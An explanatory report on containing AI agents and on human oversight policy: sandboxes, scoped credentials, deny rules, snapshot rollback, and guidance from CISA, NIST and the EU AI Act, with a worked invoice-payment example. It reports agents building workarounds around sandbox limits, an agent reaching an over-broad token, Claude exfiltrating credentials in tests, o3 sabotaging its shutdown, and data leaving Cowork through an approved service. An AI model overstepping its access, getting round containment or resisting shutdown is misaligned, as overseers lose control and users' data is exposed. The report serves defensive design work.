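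Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, even though its own experiment found that people refused few dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with that finding because an engineer checking one important change is in a much better position to judge it than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt. A company can arrange such reviews without giving up auto mode, since an "ask" rule for a particular kind of command still brings up a prompt.

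### Sandboxes

Fixed limits restrict what an agent can reach, whatever its model outputs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends setting these limits first, then using model-based checks on the actions they still allow. In an internal exercise it describes, a user unknowingly gave Claude a harmful instruction, and Claude sent credentials out of the company in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards based on the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had asked for it. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

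A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. The operating system enforces both limits on every program the agent starts. If the sandbox has no flaw, the agent cannot change files outside its folder or contact a server that nobody approved. Claude Code can therefore skip many permission prompts, and Anthropic's employees saw 84% fewer of them.

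The project's own files remain exposed, and the agent can still do anything an approved server allows. Anthropic learned this when an outsider showed that data could leave Cowork, its agent for office work, through a service on the approved list. The company now treats approving an address as permission to use everything available there. A component Anthropic had written itself failed, while the standard isolation software worked.

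Sandboxes can also make agents harder to monitor. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders its user has shared. Security teams at companies that evaluated Cowork found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not equal live monitoring. A security team may therefore have to choose between tight containment and close monitoring.

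The loss of usefulness is easier to measure. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under limits like those many companies impose. The strictest setting allowed connections only to a fixed list of addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

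The limits made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights while leaving files and the network open accounted for about three-quarters of that drop.

The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks whose standard benchmark solution no longer worked under the strictest limits. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a fall from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50. A company could predict its own losses by running a few known jobs inside the sandbox before giving any to an agent. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so explaining them beforehand might prevent some wasted effort.

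Agents rarely gave up when a limit stopped them. On two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building a workaround, such as assembling a missing tool from its source code. Inside a secure sandbox, this persistence mostly wastes money. The agent at PocketOS was also persistent, but it could reach a token with access to the whole account.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

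A sandbox does little to protect a remote service if the agent inside it has a credential with broad access to that service. The web version of Claude Code therefore keeps the engineer's GitHub token outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the agent gets a limited credential that works only with an intermediary program. That program checks each request, including which branch it would change, and adds the real token only if the request passes. An agent that misunderstood a request to "clean up old branches" would therefore be unable to delete a colleague's branch.

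Cowork gives each session its own token with reduced rights, and an administrator can revoke that token without affecting the user's access. If a token expires with the session, a thief can't use it afterwards, but expiry gives no protection before then.

A narrow credential also does little to restrict an agent that can read a file containing a broader one. Someone has to decide the scope of each credential, issue it, and widen it when it blocks a legitimate task. The intermediary needs maintenance too, and it is the kind of custom component that failed in Cowork.

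### Actions that are always denied

Deny rules apply in every mode of Claude Code, and if a company sets them centrally, neither a developer nor the approver can override them. Auto mode also has what Anthropic calls "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets outside the company. A user cannot override these, but they depend on a model recognising that an action falls under the rule, so they are firm instructions rather than fixed limits.

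True deny rules are reliable, but they miss differently worded commands with the same effect and cannot express most of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automated classifier estimated that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and a comparison with human judgements suggested that this was too high. "Never commit secrets" is a typical rule that the controls cannot enforce, because it depends on a file's contents, which no permission pattern inspects.

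Limits set where the data is stored avoid the problem of wording. For example, GitHub can protect a branch from deletion, and Cowork can share a folder in a mode that lets the agent write files but not delete them, although the agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it. These limits also slow legitimate work, because an engineer who needs to delete a protected branch has to find someone who can lift the protection. If that happens every week, the team will probably remove the protection.

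### Actions that can be undone

Some mistakes will get through, and reversibility limits how long they last. *Shall We Approve?* combines reversibility with an automated approver. Its system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records what changed. The approver reviews those changes before deciding. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

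The researchers replaced auto mode's approver in Claude Code with Caper, using the same model to make the decisions. On 682 tasks with various hazards, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks where the text of the command gave no sign of the danger, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The snapshots added about half a second to each allowed command and a second and a half to each blocked one, a small delay compared with the prompts they could replace.

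The guarantee applies only to restoring the snapshot, which covers only files inside the environment. A model still decides whether to restore it. Leaving that decision to the agent itself worked badly. In a comparison system that showed the agent its changes and let it undo them, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm.

A snapshot cannot undo anything that has left the machine, which is why Caper turns off the network. But an agent without network access cannot deploy software or send an email. An action on a remote system can be undone only if the service that holds the data allows it. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. The drawback is that data someone has good reason to erase, such as a former customer's records, also stays for two more days.

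## Official guidance: what governments ask for and what developers reply

Governments recommend many of the limits that developers have tested, including narrow credentials, isolation and ways to undo an agent's actions. They also want a person to approve an agent's most consequential actions, but Anthropic argues that it is too early to prescribe how people should supervise agents. Official guidance is expert judgement about what is prudent, so the weight it deserves depends partly on the evidence behind it.

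### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026), the American agency that protects civilian government networks, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks into five groups and give a hypothetical case for each:

| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
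|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work requires | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A system checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer | An attacker gets from a scheduling component to customers' accounts, and then to refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent does something harmful in pursuit of a goal or an instruction | An agent installing security updates also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asks it to |
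| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system is overloaded |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

In the procurement case, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction. It reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and, through the agent, can change contracts and approve payments, although nobody had decided that the tool should be able to move money.

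The agencies' advice on access would make such an attack much harder. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They want a central system to check every request as the agent makes it, and agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. They also say an agent should not be able to change its own permissions or alter the logs.

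The agencies want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete a log, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

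Outbound connections are an odd example of an action that needs human approval, because an agent that searches the web opens them constantly. A person asked about each one would soon approve them out of habit, a pattern that experimenters have measured. The agencies' advice on human review includes no remedy for this approval fatigue.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that did so would have little need for their advice on approving high-stakes actions, but the agencies know that many already use agents for riskier tasks. They begin by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Until security methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

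The agencies report no trial in which any of these controls reduced harm. They concede that current ways of evaluating agents can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Their caution makes sense for a power grid, where one mistake could be disastrous. The guidance is less useful to a company deciding whether an agent may reorganise its files, because the agencies don't estimate how much safety each control provides. Their advice on access has better outside support than their advice on approval, since both Amazon and Railway acknowledged after their incidents that access had been too broad.

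The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter follow-up on 24 July. Its suggestions include live monitoring, alerts about unusual behaviour, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Anthropic recommends similar measures.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the American standards institute, has concentrated on how an organisation can tell what an agent did and for whom. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Access systems would distinguish agents from people and identify the user each agent was acting for, and logs would link each action to the agent that took it. The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

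In the paper, NIST asks many more questions than it answers. For example, it asks whether an agent should keep one identity permanently or get a new one for each task, and how a system can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. On approval, it asks how to tie an agent's identity to its approver's and how to ensure that nobody can later deny having authorised an action.

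Suppose Priya Nair, a finance manager, approves a payment an agent prepared. If the log records only that Nair pressed "allow" at 10:02, it cannot show whether Nair approved the bank account the agent then used. A better record would link Nair, the agent, the invoice, the amount and the account. The payment system could then refuse any payment that differed from the approved one.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later blog post by two of the same authors, draws on public comments and takes firmer positions than the paper. It calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and says each agent should have its own credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also objects to running agents under a user's local account, although it acknowledges that many developers prefer this.

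The same post warns against relying too heavily on human approval. It compares an agent that asks too often to an attacker who keeps sending login requests to someone's phone until they accept one. Once people approve by habit, their approval no longer provides the intended accountability. Even a perfect technical link between Nair and the payment would prove only that Nair pressed the button, not that Nair checked the account number.

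NIST has not yet produced the demonstration, so organisations have its views on agent identity but no tested design from this project to copy. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still described the project as planned. The NIST centre responsible for the project has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the project page now uses in place of "AI".)

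### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, and its Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on whether it is an agent. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already fall under safety law. Annex III lists the others, including systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness and grade students.

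Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

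Article 14 also addresses over-reliance by requiring that a system's overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Recognising the problem in law is useful, but awareness may not help much, since reviewers in the experiments were usually confident even when they had missed a fault. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

None of this applies yet. The rules for systems on the Annex III list were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for high-risk systems built into products will apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly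 meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first.

### Should rules require a person's approval?

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) calls for explicit human authorisation for any action that is irreversible or reaches the outside world. Mallah wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. Much of the case for requiring approval is about timing. Someone watching an agent can't recall an email once it has been sent, so the last chance to prevent harm comes before the action.

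Requiring approval also helps establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. Mallah wants every action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. An approval step identifies someone when the decision is made, whereas colleagues who only share a duty to monitor the agent may each assume that another is watching.

Mallah also argues that the power to intervene can become ineffective. As an organisation hands over more work, its staff may lose the skill to notice failures or take over, even though they can still shut the agent down. The agent might also resist, and Mallah cites tests in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That model is now old, and a company can revoke an agent's credential without the agent's cooperation. The loss of skill is harder to fix, though people who approve an agent's actions by habit would probably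 lose it too.

Anthropic argues in its February study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Checking each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, and Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users move towards watching and interrupting instead. The company wants to focus on whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene".

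In a letter to NIST in March, Anthropic (2026) argued that if people had to approve every action, much of the benefit of using agents would disappear and they "might as well do the task directly". Anthropic also warned that overly detailed rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best.

The experiments on human reviewers strengthen Anthropic's case. If people at work were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a law requiring their approval would mostly produce records of approval and add very little safety. A company could comply with the law and then blame the person who approved the action.

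Anthropic's evidence is weaker outside programming because, as the company concedes, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

Neither side asks for human approval of every action. The joint guidance reserves it for high-impact actions, and Mallah for irreversible or outward-facing ones. Anthropic's products let users choose which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who lets an agent read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends an invitation. NIST and Anthropic both see approving a whole plan at once as a way to reduce the number of approval requests.

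Other companies share this common ground. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received in a consultation on agent security, separate from the one on identity. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal without a checkpoint. Several other organisations argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, because a model's own defences are not enough.

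The remaining disagreement is over whether standards should already specify which actions need approval. Mallah thinks they should, while Anthropic would let companies and users choose the method as long as people can intervene. The difference matters little for an action that takes seconds and cannot be undone, because people would have to decide beforehand to intervene in time. A delay would let them intervene later. If a bank held large payments for a day, someone could review them and cancel the bad ones without approving each payment in advance.

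### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose Nair's company receives 400 invoices a month. An agent reads them in a shared mailbox, matches them to orders and pays them through the company's bank. If each invoice takes 12 tool calls, the choice of what to approve makes a large difference to Nair's workload:

| What Nair approves | Approvals a month | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 4,800 | 1 minute | 80 hours |
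| Every payment | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| Payments over $10,000, or to a new or changed account | 30 | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The last option takes the least time overall but gives Nair ten minutes for each risky payment, enough to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. But the agent could still pay a false $9,000 invoice from a familiar supplier without asking. A monthly cap on unreviewed payments would limit the damage.

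Now suppose an attacker sends an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives a new bank account. The agent changes the supplier's details and prepares to pay $48,000. The documents would require quite different things:

| Document | Before the payment | For the record afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | A narrow credential and a person's approval | Full logs and clearly assigned responsibility | Voluntary |
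| NIST's concept paper and blog post | A separate identity for the agent, linked to whoever it works for | A link between the approval and the payment, by a method NIST has not settled | Voluntary, with the project still in planning |
| Mallah's proposal | A person's approval, because the payment leaves the company and may be irreversible | A trace to a responsible person or organisation | Proposal to NIST |
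| Anthropic's recommendations | People able to monitor and intervene, with approval if the company chooses it | Logs that support an investigation | Developer's advice |
| Article 14 | Nothing, because paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list | Nothing | Law, but not yet in application |

A strict reading of the joint guidance would keep the agent from making this payment, because moving $48,000 is hardly low-risk. The agent could still match the invoices and prepare the payments for Nair to send. If the company also used an agent to screen job applicants, Article 14 would cover that system from December 2027. The law would then require the company to be able to override the hiring agent, but would leave oversight of the payment agent to the company's own policies.

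If the money goes to the attacker, contracts, payment rules and national law determine who bears the loss. None of these documents settles that question, but they are more helpful on who inside the company should have to explain the decision. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies, so the company should have named that person before the agent made its first payment.

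If the agent paid without asking, whoever allowed it to pay suppliers whose accounts had changed without human approval should be responsible. If Nair approved the payment and the approval screen showed that the account had changed that morning, Nair should have to explain why they didn't phone the supplier first. If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, whoever designed the approval step would bear more of the responsibility. Article 26 of the AI Act offers a sensible test, although it too covers only high-risk systems. It requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

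The log has to support these distinctions. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Nair may have intended to pay the supplier, but the agent paid somebody else. The problem gets harder if the agent passes the payment to another agent. Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asks how a service at the end of such a chain, here the bank, could verify that an accountable person is at the start.

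A wrong payment might not count as a security incident if no attacker is involved. For example, an agent with a valid credential might mistake a supplier's reminder for a second invoice and pay twice. Anthropic points out in its letter that NIST's definition of an incident centres on events "without lawful authority", and that all seven of NIST's examples involve an attacker. Microsoft told NIST much the same, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. A company that relied on that definition could treat the double payment as a bookkeeping error and never examine the agent's permissions.

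Voluntary guidance may still influence who pays for losses. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect any standard NIST publishes to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to appear in insurance and government contracts. If courts treated the joint guidance the same way, a company whose agent sent $48,000 to a newly changed account without any check would have to explain why it had ignored advice published by six government agencies.
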